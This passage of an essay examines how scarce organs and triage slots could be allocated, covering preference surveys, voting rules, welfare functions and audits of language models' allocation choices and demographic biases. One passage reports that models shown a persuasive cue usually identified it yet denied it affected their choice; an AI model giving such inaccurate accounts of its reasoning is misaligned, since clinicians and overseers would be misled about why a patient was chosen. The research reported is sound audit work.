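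The interviewees also disagreed about criminal records. Some wanted serious violent crime to count, while others called a criminal record medically irrelevant or feared that considering it would worsen existing discrimination.

Even a stable and well-informed preference does not by itself justify giving some patients priority. There may be a good reason behind the preference, but someone still has to state it. If a hospital tells a patient that someone else would gain ten more years of life, the patient can question the estimate or argue that years of life should not decide the matter. If the hospital says only that most people would rather save the other patient, it has given no justification for the patient to challenge. Similarly, if a survey found that most people favoured patients of their own religion, that would not make religion relevant.

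### Can a model correct our mistakes?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote all five studies of kidney choices described above, including those that found unstable answers. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) had already proposed a reply to several of these objections. It describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose who would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. A model trained on his answers to hundreds of earlier cases could predict what he would say if he were informed, rational and impartial. If the prediction differed from his choice, he would have a reason to think again or ask for help, but he would still decide.

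They suggest doing the same for the public, which they call "artificial improved democracy". The idea goes back to US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could give some respondents extra information and measure how their answers changed. They could also vary the number of facts to see when people get confused. To test for racial bias, they could leave out race and check whether the results still put one racial group at a disadvantage.

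This works best when people's judgements rest on ignorance of the facts. Researchers could tell half of the respondents how patients with skin cancer in remission usually fare. If those respondents then gave cancer less weight than the others did, the others were probably making a mistake by their own standards. Researchers could also test a model's prediction of what people would think once informed, by informing a new group and asking them. But most of the evidence here comes from an ordinary experiment, and AI adds fairly little.

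The case for using a model to correct hasty judgements is weaker. A model can average out some random variation in a surgeon's answers, and it could catch a tired surgeon's mistake when one patient has a much stronger claim. But Boerstler and colleagues found that answers changed most in close cases, and that people had spent longer on the answers that changed. The model is therefore least dependable in close cases, where a well-rested surgeon would most want a second opinion, because its advice may only reflect which way the surgeon leaned on the day of the survey.

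Bias is the hardest to correct. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mainly rely on what people themselves regard as bias, to avoid imposing outside standards. This works for race, gender and religion, which the vast majority of their respondents wanted to ignore. But it cannot remove a prejudice that most people endorse, and most of the same respondents said that past smoking, drinking and drug use should count. Better information could correct a false belief about how heavy drinkers fare after a transplant, but it might not change the mind of someone who simply blames them.

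Researchers also can't fully check an idealised model. They can compare a model of people's actual answers with new answers, but they can't survey fully informed and impartial people, because none exist. They would have to decide which influences to correct for and when to stop, so their own values would affect the result. Cousins and colleagues' model raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. It assumes that people's choices are consistent in certain ways, and its designers ask whether it therefore describes how people decide or a tidier version of how they decide.

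Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede much of this. They write that "no mere survey" can show which features should count, and they treat an ideal observer's judgements only as evidence of what is right. They also admit that they have not tested all of their proposed corrections. Their reply is fairly convincing when the AI is used to warn a surgeon who wants to avoid making a mistake. Most of the interviewees wanted a similarly limited role for AI, with 17 of the 20 urging caution and many asking for human oversight.

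The reply is much less convincing as a way to set weights for everyone. A committee could still make good use of the surveys by treating each weight as a question to investigate. If nine in ten people would rank a heavy drinker below other patients, the committee can ask doctors how heavy drinkers fare after a transplant, and then decide openly whether blame should count at all.

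## How can conflicting values be combined into one rule?

A hospital that has surveyed people's moral judgements still has to combine their conflicting answers. Suppose three equally large groups each rank three principles for allocating livers.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Need | Benefit | Waiting time |
| 2 | Benefit | Waiting time | Need |
| 3 | Waiting time | Need | Benefit |

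Two-thirds of people prefer need to benefit, two-thirds prefer benefit to waiting time, and two-thirds prefer waiting time to need. Whichever principle the hospital adopts, two-thirds would prefer a different one, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. Voting on two principles at a time produces a winner, but the principle left out of the first vote always wins the second, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines the winner.

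### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of counting rankings fully avoids this problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) sets out his five conditions for turning people's rankings of several options into a collective ranking. No rule can meet all five when there are three or more options.

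| Condition | What it requires | A method that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Any rankings allowed | The rule works whatever rankings people submit | Majority voting on a single number, if everyone prefers figures closer to their own favourite |
| Coherence | The result ranks every option and has no cycles | Majority voting on each pair |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B | Always going by waiting time, whatever people think |
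| Independence | The order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B | Borda count, instant runoff, ranked pairs |
| No dictator | No single person's ranking always prevails | Leaving every decision to one official |

People who disagree about how much a value should count can settle it by voting on a single number. If officials ask how many points a year of waiting should earn, the median answer will beat any other in a majority vote. When people vote on several weights at once, usually no option beats all the others, because the options no longer lie along one line.

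Most voting methods give up independence instead. The Borda count gives each option more points the higher a voter ranks it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two voters. One ranks the options a, b, c and the other ranks them b, c, a. With two points for a first place and one for a second, b gets three points, a gets two and c gets one. Without c, a and b would tie, so including an option that neither voter ranks first puts b ahead of a.

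Once a committee accepts this, it can choose among many methods, and they can produce completely different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could be the same three principles.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Need, benefit, waiting time |
| 4 | Need, waiting time, benefit |
| 9 | Benefit, waiting time, need |
| 4 | Waiting time, need, benefit |
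| 2 | Waiting time, benefit, need |

Under the Borda count, waiting time wins with 25 points to 24 for benefit and 20 for need. Instant runoff eliminates waiting time, which has the fewest first-place votes, and need then beats benefit by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, which favors need over benefit, so benefit wins. The committee could therefore make any of the three principles win through its choice of a respectable voting method.

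### From rankings to welfare

Rankings leave out how much each person would gain or lose. Let u₁, u₂, …, uₙ be the gains of n people under some plan. The utilitarian sum is u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. Under the maximin rule, the best plan is the one whose smallest gain is largest.

The next table gives the average years of life that three equally large groups of patients would gain under three invented plans.

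| Plan | Sickest patients | Middle group | Healthiest patients | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit first | 1 | 8 | 12 | 21 | 96 | 1 |
| Mixed | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 | 192 | 3 |
| Need first | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

The sum favours putting benefit first, the product favours the mixed plan, and maximin favours putting need first. The product tends to favour compromises because it falls sharply when anyone's gain is close to zero.

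In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for maximising the sum of people's gains. First, he imagined someone choosing a rule with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people it affects. A rational chooser would want the highest expected gain, which is the sum divided by the number of people. Here that is 7 years for the benefit-first plan and 5 for the need-first plan. Second, he proved that if every person, and society as a whole, chooses consistently under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, then society must be maximising a weighted sum of people's gains. The theorem does not determine what the weights should be.

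Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 that this leaves no room for fair chances. If two patients would gain equally from one liver, the expected sum is the same whether a doctor tosses a coin or gives the liver to the first patient, but many people think the coin toss is better.

The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he did not let them assume equal chances. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that, with so much at stake, they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi replied with a case of two pneumonia patients and one dose of antibiotic. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Rawls's rule, maximin, seems to require giving the drug to the patient with cancer. But Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society and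 said it was not for a doctor choosing between patients. His argument therefore gives less support to sickest-first medicine than people often assume.

All these calculations depend on comparing one person's gain with another's. Suppose a year of life means four times as much to the sickest patients, so their figures become 4, 12 and 20. The sum now favours the need-first plan, and maximin favours the mixed one. The product still favours the mixed plan, because every plan's product is four times as large as before. But the product depends on where the scale starts. If the hospital measured the sickest patients' gains from a point ten years lower, making them 11, 13 and 15, the product would favour the benefit-first plan.

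Health services often count a year of life as equal for everyone. This is a decision to treat people equally rather than a finding about how much they value their lives, since no medical test can show whether a year means more to one person than to another.

### Letting people's models vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations got 70% of the donations. Lee and colleagues spent a year helping staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations decide how to weigh need against driving distance.

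Each participant chose one organisation from each of 40 to 50 pairs, and a program fitted a model to the choices. Most participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and picked whichever represented them better, the model or the rule. For each donation, all 23 participants' models ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings into a shortlist of twelve for a dispatcher.

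Almost none of the participants wanted equal votes. Lee and colleagues report that participants, on average, gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations such as food pantries, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were three staff members and eight recipient representatives, so each staff member had about five times as much say as each representative. The people who ate the food had no vote. The researchers explain that these people usually knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them.

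The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the system. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Choosing at random would have spread donations more equally, with an index of 32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

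These results are good, but the dispatcher was easy to outperform. The dispatcher handled over 100 donations a day and tended to remember organisations that had received food recently, while the program evaluated every eligible one. A rule written by one thoughtful employee might have done as well, so we can't tell from this test how much the voting helped.

Polling a separate model of each voter takes too long when there are millions of voters and a split second to decide. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used answers from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They estimated a set of weights for each visitor, then averaged the sets into one. The averaged model made the same choice as a Borda count of the separate models 98.2% of the time with two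 options and 95.1% of the time with ten.

That test shows the shortcut works, but it doesn't show that the models or the choices are good. Each visitor had answered only about 14 questions, and the features included gender and profession, which the researchers admit are contentious.

Averaging also hides disagreement. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, reused the survey that had asked people to rank kidney patients by age, drinking and cancer. Her program estimated how much people's weights varied and drew a new set of weights at random for each pair that joined the exchange, instead of giving each type of patient one fixed score. The program still had to arrange as many transplants as possible, and the share of patients who found a match stayed about the same.

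Patients of unpopular types found matches more often than with fixed scores, but less often than when the program didn't use the survey. Freedman also reports that the matched patients ranked higher in people's preferences, with a median rank of 3.24 out of 8 (where 1 is best), compared with 3.66 for fixed scores. But she measured this against the same random draws that the program was designed to satisfy, which gave the program a built-in advantage.

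### A sharing rule that won votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system at DeepMind to find a rule that people would vote for. Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each round, players chose how many of their coins to put into a common fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a rule divided it among the players.

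Suppose one player has ten coins and contributes five, while three others have two coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Basis for sharing the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

If the fund rewards the fraction contributed, the richer player ends the round with 7.5 coins and would have done better to keep all ten. When richer players stop contributing, there is less for everyone.

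The researchers trained programs to imitate human players, then trained another system to find a rule that would win those programs' votes. The resulting rule mostly paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. Among real players, it won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against paying by coins contributed and 54.5% against paying by fraction alone. In the most unequal games, it won 47.4% against paying by fraction, which was not clearly different from a tie. It also won 63.3% of votes against trained human referees.

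A second system, trained on selfish, calculating players, paid mainly the three poorer players. The richer player stopped contributing, everyone lost out, and the rule lost the vote. This offers little reassurance about majority rule, because the richer player could protect himself or herself by withholding coins. A patient with a rare disease has nothing to withhold if the majority votes to put other patients first.

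Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk to minorities and say that their results do not support "AI government". Some of them later trained a system to manage a shared resource that ran down unless players gave some back. After studying the system's behaviour, they wrote a simpler rule that worked about as well and was more popular with players.

### The voting rule inside AI training

Companies that build language models also have to combine conflicting views. They commonly ask people which of two answers is better, use the responses to fit a model that scores answers, and train the language model to get high scores. Conitzer and colleagues argue that this method implicitly applies a voting rule. They want developers to use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide openly whose views to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. They propose, for example,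 having several people rank the same answers and merging the rankings by a stated rule before training begins.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that identifies the hidden rule. Developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which also turned the kidney survey into scores. If the model can give each answer any score, it ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. Borda tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate.

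That equivalence can fail when the model calculates scores from features with fixed weights, as a points system for patients does. Such a model can rank A below B even if everyone prefers A, because the same few weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

Simple comparisons also give little information about how strongly people feel. If a group splits evenly between two options, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or both halves may feel strongly. A hospital that wanted to use the Nash product would need to know which. Under some assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to find out.

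When majority preferences form a cycle, a rule can also choose by lottery. A maximal lottery sets the odds so that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat it on average in majority comparisons. For the 23 voters, it gives benefit a 7 in 11 chance, need a 3 in 11 chance and waiting time a 1 in 11 chance. A transplant service could apply those odds to each liver, much as Britain's liver scheme uses a random draw to send some livers to a separate list.

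Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues that favours such lotteries. The result compares rules by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the welfare the rule delivers. Let η measure how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. When η is large, this ratio is at least about η for the standard training method and might be as high as a multiple of η². For a maximal lottery it is about η/2, and no rule that uses the same comparisons can guarantee a lower ratio.

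### When averaging silences a minority

People may also misreport their views to move an average. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others think it deserves 6. The average is 5, but the first person can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, so the first person would gain nothing by exaggerating if the rule used the median.

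Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) found in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, gives minorities too little influence even when everyone is honest. If 70% of people care only about need and 30% only about waiting time, the averaged rule gives need a weight of 0.7 and waiting time 0.3. When the groups disagree about two patients, the minority's choice is chosen only if that patient's lead in waiting time is more than 2.3 times the other patient's lead in need.

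Under Feffer and colleagues' assumptions about how cases vary, the minority wins about 26% of disputes, somewhat less than its 30% share of the population. In this example, the two groups disagree on about half of all cases. If their values were further apart and they disagreed on five cases in six, the minority would win only about one dispute in eight.

Dishonest reporting makes this worse. The majority could claim that a long wait should count against a patient, exaggerating just enough to cancel the weight the minority gives to waiting time. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. In their model, each group is united and able to coordinate, unlike strangers filling in a survey. But the shortfall under honest reporting does not depend on coordination.

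One alternative is to pick a respondent at random for each case and follow that person's ranking. The minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie about their ranking. However, if one respondent in a thousand held vicious views, those respondents would decide about one case in a thousand.

A proportional share of influence also does little to protect people from a prejudiced majority. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral questions with guessing the weight of an ox, where the average of many guesses came very close to the true weight. In some parts of Europe, most people are hostile to Roma people, and averaging more answers there would only measure that prejudice more precisely.

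### Discussion, and limits on the vote

Discussion can change people's views before anyone counts them, and Feffer and colleagues want more of it. The food charity's project gives some small-scale evidence that reflection helps correct mistakes that a quick survey would have built into the rule. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. A staff member who saw the volunteers' models learned that the volunteers cared less about driving time than she had thought.

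But this took several sessions per person, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out. All but one of the participants were white. Discussion can also give confident speakers more influence than a ballot would, and it rarely ends in full agreement, so a group usually still needs a vote.

Rights protect minorities differently, by excluding some options from the vote. A hospital can refuse to consider race whatever a survey finds. Noothigattu and colleagues would use their voting system only where the law does not settle the matter, and Koster and colleagues suggest building protections for minorities into the system's objective. Lee and colleagues left out recipients' addresses and types of organisation, because participants might have inferred clients' race, gender or age from them and given biased answers.

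Officials should remove forbidden options before they count the votes. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half of the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. x wins under a Borda count. If u and v are unlawful and officials remove them first, y wins.

Rights leave most of the allocation problem unsolved, though. A ban on racial criteria does not determine how much a year of waiting should count, and no right can guarantee everyone a liver when there are too few. People also disagree about which limits to set. Most would rule out using race, but the heavy drinkers whom survey respondents ranked low might reasonably ask for protection too.

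Voting seems best suited to choosing the numbers that remain after a hospital has set those limits and let patients and staff debate which facts should count. For a single number, such as the points for a year of waiting, the hospital can use the middle answer, which nobody can shift in their favour by exaggerating. The vote doesn't settle whether the people asked have the right to decide for everyone on the waiting list.

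## How do language models choose between people?

Training leaves a language model favouring some kinds of patient over others, though no committee chose those priorities. A doctor who asks a chatbot which of two patients should get a kidney can't look up these priorities, whereas patients can read the priority weights that a hospital has voted on. Researchers can find out what the model's priorities are only by asking it to choose many times, much as they would survey people.

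### Fourteen pairs of patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested language models on 14 pairs of kidney patients from an earlier survey. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. In nine pairs they differed in only one of these traits, and in the other five the traits favoured different patients. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times.

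Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured the patient with more family members to support, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, and GPT-4o favoured the one with more only when the patients were otherwise alike.

The models' answers also varied far less than people's. People gave the less common answer 17.3% of the time, while the models gave it between 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time. Some of this gap was inevitable, because running one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people once. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use the same model for many cases, so its answers as a whole are what matter.

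In a second test, the models judged the 28 pairs of patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey. People had generally put age ahead of drinking, but many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the patients' health and drinking, which no system that gave each factor a modest weight would do.

The researchers then offered a coin flip as a third option. People used it across nearly all of the 14 pairs, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models.

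Further training on human decisions, known as fine-tuning, helped in part. The researchers trained four small models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and tested them on the same people's later choices. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a much simpler program, reached 78% when trained only on the same choices. After training on data that included coin flips, the language models flipped coins too, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, so they did not reliably predict which cases left people undecided.

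### Blame and lotteries

Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study, and some readily choose a lottery. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models in 19 configurations. In each case, two patients needed a kidney, and only one had a habit that might have contributed to their illness, such as heavy drinking or smoking. When rating that patient's responsibility for the habit on a five-point scale, people gave an average of 4.42 and the models 4.43. Most people then gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, but the models usually chose a lottery and said that deciding by behaviour would be unfair. Using a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, did not bring the models' choices closer to people's.

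Both the models and the questions changed between the two studies, so the results don't establish that models have become more willing to leave hard choices to chance. Dickerson and colleagues listed drinking as one fact among three, while Hosseini and colleagues described a patient losing the kidney because of a bad habit, which draws attention to blame. We would have to put the old questions to the new models to find out which change mattered.

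### Sharing out work and treasure

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 recipients, which were themselves smaller language models of varying ability. Giving most tasks to the ablest recipients produced more correct answers for the cost, while spreading them around was more equal. The benchmark scores each allocator by

(1 − G) × R

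where G is the Gini index of inequality, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and R is the number of correct answers per unit of cost. The researchers also tried some simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − G) | Return (R) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the top performers | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
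| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean utilitarian, accepting severe inequality for the sake of total output. The returns make this doubtful. No model got above 69.46, little more than half of what the top-performer rule achieved, so the models created a lot of inequality without gaining much from it. That looks more like poor allocation than a commitment to the greatest total good. (The models could see only the last three rounds in detail, which put them at a disadvantage against rules that used running totals.)

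*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), by contrast, found that models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to put equal distribution ahead of the patient's benefit in forced choices about patients with rare diseases. A label such as "utilitarian" therefore seems to describe a model's behaviour on one kind of task at most.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that models failed to use money to compensate people who received less. Some models also behaved very differently when they could pick a division from a menu instead of drawing one up themselves.

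*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the position of a recipient. In one question, four pirates divide ten items that are worth $236 to one of them. That pirate gets $73 worth, more than the $59 that would be a quarter of the total, and the model is asked whether this is acceptable. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions that 150 people had answered, and matched the individual human answers 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, matched 61%, less than the much smaller Phi-4.

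Compared with people, the models more strongly favoured divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. Some people accepted swaps that helped another recipient but left themselves worse off, which the models almost never did. Since each model was playing a recipient, these results may be better evidence of how it would bargain on someone's behalf than of how it would divide goods among strangers.

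### Are some lives worth more to a model?

The most alarming results come from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or another. For each country they then fitted a curve,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives and U is how highly the model ranks saving them. From these curves they calculated exchange rates, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

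A high exchange rate between lives can come from insensitivity to numbers as well as from strong favouritism. Suppose a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. The model then values one Japanese life as much as about 10 American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The ratio is also about 10 if a is 0.1 and the gap in b is only 0.23, but then the model barely favours either country and barely responds to the number of lives.

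Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged the use of forced choices. They asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 11, on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it answered "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries appeared. This is a strong objection to treating the exchange rates as the model's settled values, but it is less reassuring about allocation. If a hospital has one kidney to allocate and its software offers no lottery, the model cannot answer neutrally, and whatever leaning the forced choice brings out will decide who gets the kidney.

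Small additions to the question also change models' answers. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five families of models, including GPT-5.2, which of two groups to save. They then added a short cue, such as a statement that the user would prefer to save one group. The cues moved the choice rate by 15 percentage points on average, while repeating the original question moved it by 1.1. About 18% of the statistically significant shifts went against the cue. When the researchers followed up on a sample of these reversals, the models usually identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice, so a doctor who asks a model why it chose one patient can't rely on the answer.

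Different models can also disagree, so a patient's outcome in a hard case might depend on which company's model the hospital had bought. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five agreed on 79. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, at 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Madur had picked those 21 because the models disagreed on them, so a low figure was inevitable. Reasoning raised agreement to 0.23, though the increase could be statistical noise.

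### The same patient with one detail changed

Some hospitals are already trying out language models in emergency triage. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) built 9,346 cases from hospital records and made a copy of each with only the patient's gender and first name changed. Five models then rated how urgent each case was. The rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. When DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings differed, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. Nemotron's changes favored men and women almost equally often, so its average ratings for men and women could look fair even though thousands of patients got a different rating for no medical reason.

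Hiding the patient's name, age and gender cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate of changed triage ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, which is about the rate for running an identical case twice. Its agreement with human ratings fell only slightly. Telling models to reason step by step made all five agree less with the human ratings and made four of them change their ratings more often.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on children's emergency visits. The researchers added one phrase to each case, such as a note that the family needed an interpreter or that the department was crowded, and told the models to ignore such information. Qwen2.5-7B still changed its triage rating 16% of the time. After the researchers trained it on more than 117,000 triage cases, this fell to 5%. Larger models and models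 built for medicine did not reliably change their ratings less often. Some of the changes may have been sensible, since one phrase reported a recent hospital stay for a related complaint, which a nurse might well consider.

Bias can move a group up the queue as well as down. Omar and colleagues ran 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, through nine models. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models sent patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care more often than the comparison group. They also recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often. When beds are scarce, treating a patient as urgent unnecessarily makes others wait longer.

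### Contradictions in a queue

To rank a long queue, a system can compare people two at a time and combine the results. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, checked whether models contradict themselves when they do this. Even a single model can produce the kind of cycle that divided voters do, putting household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The coefficient of consistency is

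ζ = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of cycles of three and T_max is the largest number possible. Five households can produce at most five such cycles, so a model that produces two scores 0.6.

The researchers also measured how much the final ranking changed from one run to the next. On records of homeless households and emergency patients, Llama's choices contradicted one another least, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. An agency that checked only one of these measures could pick the wrong model for its purpose. Neither measure detects a consistent bias, since a model that always ranked women last could score perfectly on both.

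### Should a model copy the majority?

Several of these studies treat matching people's choices as the goal. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and GPT-5.4 which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

A model could achieve this just by following the majority. If 80% of people prefer the first life, a model that always picks it will agree with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Such a model predicts well, but its choices never reflect what the other 20% prefer. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on human judgements of fairness, those models also improved mainly by moving towards the most common human answer.

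The majority may also be wrong. A hospital that refuses to punish patients for past drinking might think the models that chose a lottery gave the better answer. Relying on the model for this would still be unwise, because the next version might answer differently. If the hospital wants to ignore past drinking, it should say so in its rule.

### Decide, abstain or set out the options?

A model that allocates kidneys can't abstain the way a survey respondent can, because the kidney has to go to somebody. Even flipping a coin is a decision to give both patients equal chances. The model can abstain by passing the case to a doctor, but this helps only if it passes on the right cases, and the fine-tuned models in Dickerson and colleagues' study mostly hesitated in the wrong ones.

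A model could instead report which of Ines, Karl and Dora would get the liver by need, by expected benefit and by waiting time, and leave the choice to the hospital. But an ordinary program can work out those three answers more reliably once it has the facts. The language model would be more useful for finding the facts in pages of notes, where a nurse can check them. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that language models coped better than conventional machine learning with missing information in emergency triage, which gives some support for this use. The model would still make mistakes, but staff could correct a wrong age or diagnosis without having to guess at the model's values.

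The best argument for letting a model decide is consistency. Two patients with the same record could get the same answer in different cities, which separate committees can't guarantee. Researchers can also test a model on hundreds of thousands of altered cases, which they couldn't do with a doctor. But consistency depends on hospitals describing their patients in the same way, and one stray sentence in a record can change the model's answer.

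Consistency also has a drawback. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have one kidney and the same two kinds of patient, and 83% of doctors would choose the first kind. About 170 patients of the second kind get a kidney if doctors decide, but none do if every hospital uses a model that always sides with the majority. That improves about 170 decisions if the majority is right, but if reasonable people disagree, patients of the second kind are refused at every hospital even though some doctors would have chosen them.

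A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, and that this tendency is stronger among more accurate models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that models share a narrower range of values than any human population it examined. Madur's disputed cases show that models still differ on some hard questions, but not enough to replace the variety among doctors.

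## What gives an allocating system the right to decide?

Suppose a hospital finds a language model that gives consistent answers, ignores patients' names, and picks the patients who turn out to gain the most years of life. Most complaints about today's models would not apply to it. But the hospital would still have to explain what gives it, or the company that trained the model, the right to decide who gets a kidney and to expect everyone else on the list to accept the decision.

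Whether an outcome is good, whether people accept it, and whether somebody had the right to impose it are separate questions. If a retired surgeon broke into a transplant office and redirected a liver to the patient who would gain most from it, the outcome might be better than the official one and the public might approve, but the surgeon would still have had no right to do it. San Francisco's elected school board had the right to vote to end the city's lottery in October 2026, even though parents had shown more support for another plan. A transplant committee that misreads a blood test can make a bad decision that still binds people until someone corrects it.

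### Where could the right come from?

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authority normally rests on the service it provides to the people under it. One person has authority over others if following that person's directives would help them act on the reasons they already have better than judging for themselves would. Once they accept the authority, its directives replace their own weighing of those reasons.

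Raz's argument can justify telling Dora to go without a liver, even though she has good reason to want one, because he counts moral reasons too. Dora has reason not to take a liver that someone else has a stronger claim to, and she is badly placed to judge whether Karl's claim is stronger than hers. On this view, a program could have authority over patients and doctors if it compared the two claims more accurately than any of them could, and it would not obviously matter that it was a machine.

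But that authority would cover only part of the job. Doctors can check a program's survival estimates against what happens to patients, but they have no similar way to check how much a year of waiting should count. Raz also accepts that on some questions, people deciding for themselves matters more than deciding correctly, and how much to count a year's wait may be one of them. And if two programs both outperformed the doctors but gave different answers about Karl and Dora, Raz's test would give no obvious way to choose between the programs.

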